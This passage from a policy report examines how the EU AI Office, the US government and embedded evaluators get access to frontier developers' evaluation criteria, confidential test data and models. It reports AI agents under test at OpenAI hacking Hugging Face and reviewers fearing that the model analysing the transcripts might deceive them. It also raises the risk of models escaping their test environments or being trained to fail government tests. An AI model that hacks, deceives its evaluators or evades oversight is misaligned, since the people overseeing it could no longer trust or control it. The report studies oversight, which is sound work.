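Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can test the model if the written answers are insufficient, after consulting the board of member states' representatives. It can also test the model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In that case, it need not show that the answers were insufficient. The Commission can request access through an API (an interface that lets other software query the model) or other technical means, including source code. It can also appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

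Such a test can show how much depends on the developer's decision rule, though it doesn't reveal the rule itself. Officials could give the hypothetical model eight attempts at each task instead of three. Its expected score would rise from 49% to 83%, and the developer would have to explain why three attempts was a realistic limit on an attacker.

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*. This duty covers trade secrets and source code, except in cases set out in the trade secrets Directive, such as when someone reveals wrongdoing in the public interest. The authorities must request only strictly necessary data, protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures, and delete it once they no longer need it.

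A contributor to Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cautioned that trade-secrecy claims would make enforcement harder despite these protections. A developer could dispute what is "strictly necessary", for example by conceding that officials need to know the number of attempts but denying that they need the tasks. Article 78 also lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, where necessary, if they have a confidentiality arrangement with it that guarantees adequate protection. The article gives the developer no veto over this, and every exchange adds people who could leak the secret.

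### Testing out of the developer's sight

The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission conducts evaluations under Article 92. A decision requesting access must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. It may also set minimum speeds, so that a developer can't obstruct a long test with a slow connection.

Access can range from ordinary queries through an API to the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are in effect the model itself). Officials may also ask to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. Access may include every level that the developer grants its own employees, and this list isn't exhaustive. The article's only limit is that access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation.

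Some tests require more than API access. Officials can learn little about how much information on pathogens a model can provide by testing a public version that refuses to discuss them, so they would want a version without the refusals, which the developer might use only internally. Few evaluations would require a copy of the weights, and officials could check a decision rule without any of this access.

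The Commission may also require a developer to disable any logging that could record the officials' access, as far as this is necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This keeps the Commission's tests secret from the developer. If the AI Office sent a model 100 secret hacking tasks with logging on, the developer would have all 100 tasks and the model's answers. It could train the next version on them, and the AI Office would need to write new tasks.

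Switching logs off makes it harder for a developer to notice that someone has stolen an evaluator's password or that a model under test has broken out of its environment. The Regulation's limit, in substance "as far as necessary", should allow a compromise in which the developer records who connected, when, and how much data left the premises, but not what the officials asked or what the model answered.

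Outside experts may do some of the testing. In judging their independence, the Commission must consider:

- whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider,
- whether the Commission has appointed the expert to conduct evaluations before,
- whether the expert has had contracts with the provider concerned, or any other provider, in at least the previous 12 months.

None of these automatically disqualifies anyone. Evaluators gain experience with unreleased models mostly by working with developers, so if the Commission applied the contract test strictly, it would lose many of the people who know the work best.

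Experts must commit to keeping what they see confidential, and the Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them. They also come under Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which imposes professional secrecy on EU officials even after they leave. A developer can submit reasoned observations about an expert's independence or competence. The Commission may end an appointment if the expert fails to protect confidential information, or if the developer's observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

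### A confidentiality ring for the defence

The Regulation's confidentiality ring exists to benefit an accused developer. Articles 91 and 92 already give the Commission access to a developer's criteria, so it doesn't need the ring to read them.

When the Commission suspects a breach of the Act, it can open proceedings that may end in a fine. It then sends the developer its preliminary findings, and the developer may ask to see the evidence, which may include other companies' secrets. For example, the Commission might accuse developer A of testing too leniently, based on a comparison of A's three attempts per task with the rules of developers B and C. A can't answer the comparison without seeing it, but B and C don't want a competitor to read their criteria.

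Article 8 resolves this by giving A's advisers more access than A. A receives every document that the findings mention, with business secrets redacted. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom A hires and names in advance, can see the documents on the Commission's file without redactions. Neither A nor its advisers can see the Commission's internal documents. The advisers may not be employees of A. They may not pass on what they read to anyone outside the ring, including A, and may use it only for these and related proceedings. The Commission can provide the documents electronically or only on its own premises.

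The ring makes it harder for A to defend itself. For example, A's outside expert might see that B allows ten attempts but couldn't ask A's engineers whether B's tasks are comparable. Within a week of getting access, the advisers can ask the Commission for a non-confidential version that A may read, or for more advisers to join the ring. The Commission limits this extra access to exceptional cases where A's right to be heard makes it indispensable. In exceptional cases, it can also withhold or redact a document even from the ring if disclosure would probably hurt the document's owner more than it would help the defence.

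An adviser may also go to work for A or another company in the same markets. The Regulation doesn't forbid this, but if it happens during the investigation or within three years of its end, the adviser and A must tell the Commission, and the adviser must give an assurance that they no longer have access to the documents. The adviser will still have whatever they remember. They would soon forget most of a thousand-question test, but would probably remember a decision rule such as "half the tasks in ten attempts".

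### A decision rule as a business secret

Article 9 of the Regulation provides a procedure for disputed secrets. It covers documents and information that the Commission obtains for proceedings, so a developer can't use it to resist an earlier request under Article 91. Officials may well have read the secret by the time the procedure begins, and the dispute is about who else may read it.

Suppose the Commission has opened proceedings against developer A and drafted a decision stating that A allows three attempts per task. The Commission wants others to be able to read the decision, and A claims that its decision rule is a business secret. The claim would proceed as follows:

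1. The Commission asks A to mark the passages that it considers secret and sets a deadline.
2. The Commission can require A to substantiate the claim for each document or part of a document. A general statement that its test methods are confidential would not do. A would have to explain how a competitor could profit from knowing that it allows three attempts.
3. The Commission can also require a non-confidential version, with a concise description of each redaction. A might replace "three attempts" with a blank and describe it as "the number of attempts allowed per task". If A ignores these requests, the Commission may treat the rule as not confidential.
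4. If the Commission decides that the rule isn't a business secret, or that an overriding interest justifies disclosing it anyway, it notifies A that it intends to disclose the rule unless A objects within one week.
5. If A objects, the Commission may adopt a reasoned decision that sets a date for the disclosure, at least one week after it notifies A of the decision.

The last week gives A time to ask the EU's courts to stop the disclosure.

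As in the American states, A would probably lose a claim to protect the number of attempts but have a much better case for protecting a private set of tasks. An answer key on how to grow a pathogen should also be protected, even if it has no commercial value, because Article 9 covers "other confidential information" as well as business secrets.

The procedure resembles the one Hattingh proposed for the American laws. The overriding interest in step 4 partly serves the same purpose as his public-interest exception. The Court of Justice gave authorities and courts a similar weighing role in its Dun & Bradstreet judgment on credit scoring. But Hattingh wanted the redactions in every published framework reviewed. In the EU, a developer that removes its decision rule from the public summary of its framework faces this procedure only if the Commission opens proceedings and the rule becomes part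 of them.

### What the industry got changed

The Commission consulted on a draft of the Regulation in the spring. CCIA Europe, the Brussels arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, objected to much of the draft in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). Most of its objections concern either how much access the Commission can have to a company or how well it protects the information it obtains.

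| CCIA Europe's objection in April 2026 | Final text of July 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days to answer preliminary findings is too short; at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days, and the Commission may extend its deadline on a reasoned request | Partly |
| One week to object to a disclosure is too short; extensions for large or complex sets of documents | Still one week, with no specific provision for extensions | No |
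| The 50-page limit on observations needs a waiver | Still 50 pages, not counting evidential annexes, with no waiver | No |
| Employee-level access is disproportionate; an API should be the preferred method | Employee-level access remains possible, with no stated preference for an API | No |
| The Commission should not be able to have logging disabled | It can, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require | No |
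| Developers cannot formally object to an expert | They can submit reasoned observations, and the Commission may end the appointment | Mostly |
| Experts need mandatory security checks and a duty to delete data | The Commission must assess their security, and Article 78's duties on cybersecurity and deletion apply to them | Mostly |
| One expert could evaluate several competing developers | No ban | No |
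| Developers cannot propose secure ways to share real-time data | The Commission may invite proposals | Partly |
| The Commission should not be able to order interim measures against a model before opening proceedings | It can, in urgent cases where it finds an apparent infringement | No |

CCIA Europe had the most success in securing protection for secrets after they leave the company, and little in limiting what the Commission can obtain. This is a good outcome for a regulator trying to check a verdict, because a leak harms a developer more than an official reading the secrets does, and tighter rules for experts place little burden on the regulator.

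Some of the failed objections were weak. CCIA Europe wanted the Regulation to require the Commission to give reasons for requesting access to a model, but Article 92 already does. It also opposed appointing evaluators directly from the scientific panel, which Article 92 expressly permits.

Its objection to the one-week period is stronger. The Regulation allows extensions of time limits "set by the Commission", which arguably excludes the week to object in Article 9 because the Regulation itself sets it. A developer with one disputed number can object in a day, but one that receives notices about 200 passages in its test documents would have a week to find the people who wrote them and explain each passage. Two things reduce this pressure. The developer should already have substantiated its claims earlier, and if it objects, the Commission must adopt a reasoned decision before disclosing.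 Even so, a developer that misses the deadline could permanently lose a valuable secret.

On access to the file, CCIA Europe wanted stronger rights of defence for accused developers and fewer outsiders seeing unredacted documents. These aims are hard to combine because an accused developer benefits from seeing more of the file, while a company whose secrets are in it benefits from others seeing less. CCIA Europe's members could be in either position. The final text keeps unredacted access within the confidentiality ring and lets the Commission decide on redactions, which CCIA Europe had found particularly concerning.

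### The first requests

In August 2026, the Commission made its first regulatory move under the Act, asking more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia for information about safety, security and how they train their models. Borak (2026) reported the requests in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, citing a Commission spokesman. They followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

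Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), a compliance firm's later summary of reporting by the news site Euractiv, divides the requests differently. In this account, the Commission sent the safety and security questions to selected developers of the most advanced models. It sent a separate set on copyright, including the public summaries of training content, to more than 30 companies. The two accounts may be compatible. If the questions about training that Borak mentions were the copyright set, 30 would be the total number of companies the Commission contacted, and fewer would have had to explain their safety measures.

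The safety questions covered:

- cybersecurity and the physical protection of infrastructure,
- measures to stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model,
- the access that developers give to outside evaluators,
- what developers did about those evaluators' safety recommendations,
- how developers monitor the use of a model after release.

None of the reported questions covers thresholds or decision rules. The question about evaluators' recommendations comes closest, because an honest answer would show where an outside evaluator disagreed with the developer's verdict and what the developer did next. The Commission may have had less need to ask signatories of the Code about their criteria, since they must already give it unredacted frameworks and Model Reports.

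Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission had not sent the requests to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. A conversation can be quicker than a formal request, and Article 91 provides for a structured dialogue beforehand. But the fines the article mentions are for misleading answers to a formal request. If a developer has described its decision rule only in a meeting, the Commission should ask for that account in writing.

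The Commission did not name the recipients. According to Nemko Digital, Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received requests, and none had replied by the time it published. An insufficient answer would entitle the AI Office to test the company's model under Article 92, but a request is not a finding that the company has broken the law.

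## The US federal review of frontier models under a secret framework

The US federal government also reviews some frontier models, but developers take part voluntarily and the government has not published its rules. Nothing it has made public requires developers to hand over their evaluation criteria. The government tests the models against its own classified criteria. Outsiders therefore cannot see the developers' criteria or the government's, and trade secret protection explains only why the developers' criteria are withheld.

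### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) gave several departments 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

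The departments also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered,
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners,
- help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

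Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and non-disclosure. Insider risk would include an official stealing or misusing a model. A limit on use might stop an agency from running the model for its own purposes after the review. The order leaves the terms to the framework and creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a signed agreement or another law, such as the statutes that bar officials from revealing trade secrets. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden advised developers to plan their own protocols for protecting confidential information during a review.

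The order disclaims any mandatory licensing, but ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. If so, a developer worried about its release date would find it hard to refuse a request for its evaluation criteria, even if the framework allowed it to.

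### The model, or the criteria too?

Whether officials make such requests is unknown. The order mentions access to models but not a developer's tasks, grading, thresholds or decision rule. Officials might still ask how a model did on the developer's own tests, if only to decide whether to test it for coverage. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, said participants might face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and red-teaming results (the results of deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it had previewed its plans and "the models' capabilities" to the government, which could mean anything from a page of scores to the complete test files.

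If the NSA has only the model, it can reach its own verdict but can't check the developer's. Suppose the NSA's threshold is solving half of a set of hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The hypothetical model described earlier would solve 67% on average and be covered. If the developer allows three attempts at tasks of the same difficulty, it gets 49% and concludes that the model hasn't reached the developer's threshold. Without the developer's criteria, the NSA couldn't tell whether the verdicts differ because of the number of attempts, the choice of tasks or the elicitation. It also wouldn't know whether to distrust the developer's other verdicts.

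The order's benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities, so they do not cover many of those other verdicts. The NSA's tests would not show whether Anthropic was right that Mythos 5.2 could not help make novel biological weapons, or whether the model had doubled the pace of the company's research.

A bill in Congress would go further on both points. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would have to give the NSA the model and information about their safety tests and training. The reviews would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons. "Information about safety tests" could still mean a summary, so the implementing regulations would have to name the decision rule if a regulator wanted it.

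### What each kind of secrecy hides

Developers keep their criteria secret partly to protect themselves from competitors, while the government does so mainly on national security grounds. What outsiders cannot check depends on which kind of secrecy applies.

| What is withheld | What outsiders cannot check |
|---|---|
| The developer's criteria | Whether the developer's verdict follows from its test results, and whether its tests were hard enough |
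| The NSA's benchmarks and threshold | Whether the NSA tests for the right dangers, and whether it holds every developer to the same standard |
| The framework | What officials may ask developers for, how they must protect it, and what limits apply to a review |
| The list of trusted partners | Whether the government favours particular companies or political allies |

Showing the developer's criteria to the NSA would deal with only the first of the four rows. The government could publish the framework without revealing any developer's criteria. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* pointed out in September that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the outcome of a review. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company submitted its Astra model for review and found the process "productive". The public learned that a review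 had taken place, but not what standard the NSA applied or whether Astra met it.

### The decision not to publish

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time. The next day it held meetings with companies to go over the text, and three people familiar with the discussions said the White House did not plan to publish it (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Only participating companies would get the details. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller firms attended the meetings (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

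The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, which policymakers had expected to see. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official's reply that just because things are unclassified doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

People briefed on the meetings described some of the secret framework's contents for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed-source models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and "national security risks", but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models. During a review, the government would store the model in a high-security environment, limit staff access and log who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which makes sense for testing because later training can change a model's capabilities.

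If this account is right, the framework has some of the protections a developer would want before sharing its secrets. But a company that has not seen the NSA's benchmarks has only two undefined phrases to help it judge whether its next model will meet the threshold for coverage.

More than two dozen organisations from left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House in early September to publish the framework. Gold (2026) first reported their letter in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. In the letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), the organisations warned that unaccountable governance of such an important technology would probably erode public trust, and argued that Congress needs full access to the framework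 while it considers AI legislation. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that saw the preview can plan around the rules, while the smaller and open-source developers who were mostly left out cannot.

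### The public-records lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act. On 1 September it sued the White House Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. It asked the federal court in Washington to order the release of unclassified records by 30 September. Allen (2026) explains the lawsuit in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, published on the organisation's website.

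Within two weeks, the government released 132 pages that were almost entirely redacted. Marcus (2026) learned little from them beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 15 September the parties filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework, the terms on which companies join the federal clearinghouse GOLD EAGLE, the identities of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse.

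On 30 October the government refused to release any of its records on the framework, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. The Information reported the refusal in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government's letter came with an index of the 30 withheld records, which Bot Mutiny described in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

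| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privilege for presidential communications, internal deliberations or legal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | The same privileges |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential commercial information |

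The government claims the exemption for commercial confidentiality only for the messages about trusted partners, because it says the names come from confidential customer lists. It has not claimed that exemption for the framework, so it is not arguing, at least under that exemption, that publishing the framework would expose a developer's trade secrets.

The government's national security claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, because the exemption applies only to properly classified information. The framework may contain some classified passages, or the government may have classified it later, but the government says it cannot separate any releasable passage from the rest of the seven pages. The claim about internal deliberations also looks weak for a finished framework, since that privilege normally protects drafts and advice. The privilege for presidential communications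 may be harder to overcome.

Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's claims by 6 November, and no later ruling or release has come to light. A judge could test those claims by reading the seven pages in private before deciding.

Even if Protect Democracy won completely, the NSA's criteria would stay secret because the narrowed request doesn't cover the benchmarks. But a win could show whether the government asks developers for their evaluation criteria.

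### How much of the government's criteria needs to be secret

The risk of gaming is a much better reason for the NSA to hide its tests from developers than for developers to hide theirs from a regulator. A developer that knew the NSA's tasks could train a model to fail them and so avoid designation and review. Some tasks may also be dangerous to publish, for example because they rely on an unpatched software flaw.

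A Semafor columnist added a strategic reason for the secrecy. He argued that the review is mostly meant to give the government early knowledge of what is coming, and that a government would want to keep what it learns about offensive and defensive cyber capabilities private anyway. He accepted that nobody approves drugs or tests car safety by secret methods, and that the secrecy doesn't inspire confidence.

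These arguments justify hiding the tasks and some of the results, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding the threshold and the decision rule. A rule such as "half the tasks within five attempts" doesn't reveal which tasks the NSA uses, and a developer that read it still couldn't calculate its score. The arguments hardly justify hiding the framework, apart from details such as where the government stores the models.

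Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, makes a similar distinction in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). She accepts that a security review before release is reasonable and that some technical detail should stay classified. She proposes a public screen that developers can use to find out whether to expect a review, and secret benchmarks for the review itself. Her precedent is export control. For decades the US government has published the thresholds at which its rules apply, such as key lengths for encryption and performance figures for computing hardware, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Companies could work out their obligations without learning how the government assessed the technology.

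The comparison works less well for AI than for encryption. A company knows a key length from its own design, but it has to test a model to discover its cyber capabilities, and the results depend on the tasks and conditions. The computing power used in training is easier to measure in advance, but as De Mooy herself notes, developers can stay below a computing threshold or add capabilities afterwards with little computing power. A public screen would therefore make reviews more predictable without letting anyone check the NSA's verdict. Also publishing the number of attempts and the pass mark would help with checking, since a developer could apply the same rule to its own tasks and estimate where its model stood.

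She also wants developers to be able to challenge a determination. They would get written reasons, with narrow redactions for national security, and could appeal to another authority. If the 30 days passed without a decision, the developer could release the model. Since the benchmarks are classified, an appeal over the choice of tasks would probably need representatives with security clearances, much like the outside advisers in the EU's confidentiality ring.

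The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the secrecy defeats the purpose of evaluation. A government evaluator is supposed to give the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims, and nobody can trust a second opinion from unknown evaluators using unknown criteria. Cato would allow targeted restrictions on information that could help an attacker, but it sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for evaluating one.

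Cato and the Semafor columnist disagree about what the review is for. If it only gives the government an early look, the public isn't asked to rely on the result, so it loses less from the secrecy. But the government has already delayed one company's release and taken another's models off the market. Developers may also start to advertise that a model has completed the review, an incentive De Mooy thinks the government could offer. In either case, the result affects people outside the government, which makes Cato's argument much stronger.

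The European Commission's regulation on evaluations, described above, shows that a regulator can publish its procedure while hiding its tasks.

Congress could examine the American criteria without publishing them, because its members can read classified material. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and that incoming committee chairs have promised oversight of AI companies and of the industry's ties to the White House. From January, those committees will be able to subpoena the framework and the NSA's benchmarks. The administration may resist by claiming privilege, as it has in court. A committee would also need the developer's own criteria to find out whether the NSA and the developer reached different verdicts on the same model, and why.

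## Outside evaluators inside the laboratories

Frontier developers have begun inviting outsiders to read some of their confidential records. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let three researchers into its offices to study a security incident, and in September several developers promised to work with outside evaluators more regularly. These arrangements are governed by contracts, so each developer can negotiate what the evaluators see and may publish.

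### Six days at OpenAI

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI then let two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, investigate with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), includes the terms of their access along with their findings.

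OpenAI and the reviewers had planned a two-day visit, starting on the evening of 29 July. For that visit and a second in early August, the reviewers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back for a third visit and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search, some of which they already had. In total, they spent six days on the premises, saw about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning and 1.2 million entries from a message log, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

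To check how complete the records were, they drew 100 random messages from the log and looked for each one in the transcripts. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the relevant activity. A regulator could check a developer's test results in a similar way, for example by comparing the list of test runs with a separate record of computing use.

The evaluators couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for each dataset. They thought it unlikely that anything had materially altered the message log before they received it, but couldn't rule it out. The agreement limited them to seven questions, which didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

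They also couldn't read everything they were given. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), so the reviewers delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model and one of the two under investigation. They spot-checked its work, found errors, and said they might not have noticed if it had deliberately misled them. A regulator that demanded every transcript from a large evaluation would face the same problem, and should avoid relying on the developer's own model to analyze them.

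None of the seven questions was about thresholds or decision rules, but the reviewers learned that some tasks in the hacking benchmark were impossible as set. As they understood it, OpenAI's scorer also did not check whether a model had used the intended method. The first flaw makes a model look weaker, and the second can make it look stronger. If 10% of the tasks are impossible, a model that solves 49% of the full set has solved 54% of the solvable tasks, which would move it from below a 50% threshold to above it. A reader of a system card could not detect this.

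### Redactions that the reviewers could describe

OpenAI agreed from the start that the reviewers could publish the high-level scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The reviewers' private report to the company contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning. OpenAI cited intellectual property and allowed only 30 in the public version, so the reviewers paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some quantities and some context about how it had trained and used the main model.

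The reviewers could say publicly whether these redactions mattered. They state on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to the conclusions. Under the American state laws described earlier, a developer describes and justifies its own redactions, whereas here the description came from reviewers who had read the redacted text and had no commercial reason to hide it.

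Wijk and colleagues admitted that they had another reason to be accommodating. They wrote that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that a harsh report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This concern affected their judgement calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stood by their conclusions and praised OpenAI for answering questions and sharing more data than it had first offered.

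### The September pledges and the accord

OpenAI had used outside testers for years. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence for, the company's claims about capabilities and safeguards. The new idea in September 2026 was to embed evaluators inside the company so that they could follow a model's development instead of only testing a nearly finished product.

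Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to do this and said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI and promised "employee-like access". OpenAI also endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the auditor's reports. The accord creates no legal duty and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out, doesn't set up a common auditor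 or specify a testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

An auditor under the accord would check whether a company's controls work as intended, so a lenient decision rule could pass, as it could in Illinois. The auditor's report would go to the board, and the government would not get a copy.

### What the developers have done since

The pledges soon led to disputes over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people who said that in early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, because they feared exposing their trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI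 said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Six METR researchers have also received employee-level access to Anthropic, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, a collection of industry reactions from 16 October. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the step but doubted that six people could audit a frontier developer. He argued that people with employee-level access have as much to read as an employee does, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

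OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
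| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December; no published results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

This is well short of what Altman promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and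 that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but noticed that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. None has the job of checking its thresholds for biological or cyber capabilities either. Transluce comes closest to inspecting evaluation criteria, because it will read non-public tests and judge whether they are any good. The decision rule may come later. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results inform decisions to release a model.

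### Proposals for a proper audit

METR has asked for considerably more access than OpenAI gave it. After the Hugging Face incident, it argued that a thorough investigation requires investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data with automated tools, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In October it proposed a broader assessment of unreleased models, in which outsiders would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's current pilot is narrower than this.

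In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) proposed that an outsider check whether a company follows its own safety framework. They considered leaks one of the main drawbacks of such a review, and distinguished what the reviewer may read from what is published afterwards. Like the Illinois audit, such a review might not catch a lax decision rule.

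Brundage, Dreksler, Homewood and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to verify a company's safety claims and judge its practices against outside standards. They argue that publication can't replace auditing because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. Auditors would therefore get deep but secure access to non-public information. The proposal has four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The levels would let readers distinguish a six-day visit from a permanent presence, since both could be described as "independently evaluated".

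The evaluators have also set their own minimum conditions. In September, more than 200 researchers signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI.

These proposals all call for evaluators to read more than they publish, but they differ on who should decide what stays out of the public version. OpenAI's position in September was that assessors should control their findings while developers protect sensitive information. That division breaks down when a finding depends on sensitive information, as it often will. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

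Under Transluce's contract, OpenAI can request redactions to the public report, but the complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A law could build on this arrangement by requiring that a regulator also receive the complete version, with no change to the public one. OpenAI already accepts that some people outside the assessor's team will read the full text, so it would have to object to sharing it with government officials in particular.

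### Choosing and paying the evaluator

The most common objection is that developers choose their own evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised OpenAI for approving members of the assessors' teams, selecting the staff they may interview and giving each group different terms. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The evaluators argued against this kind of tie in their letter. Goodfire's position is also awkward, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

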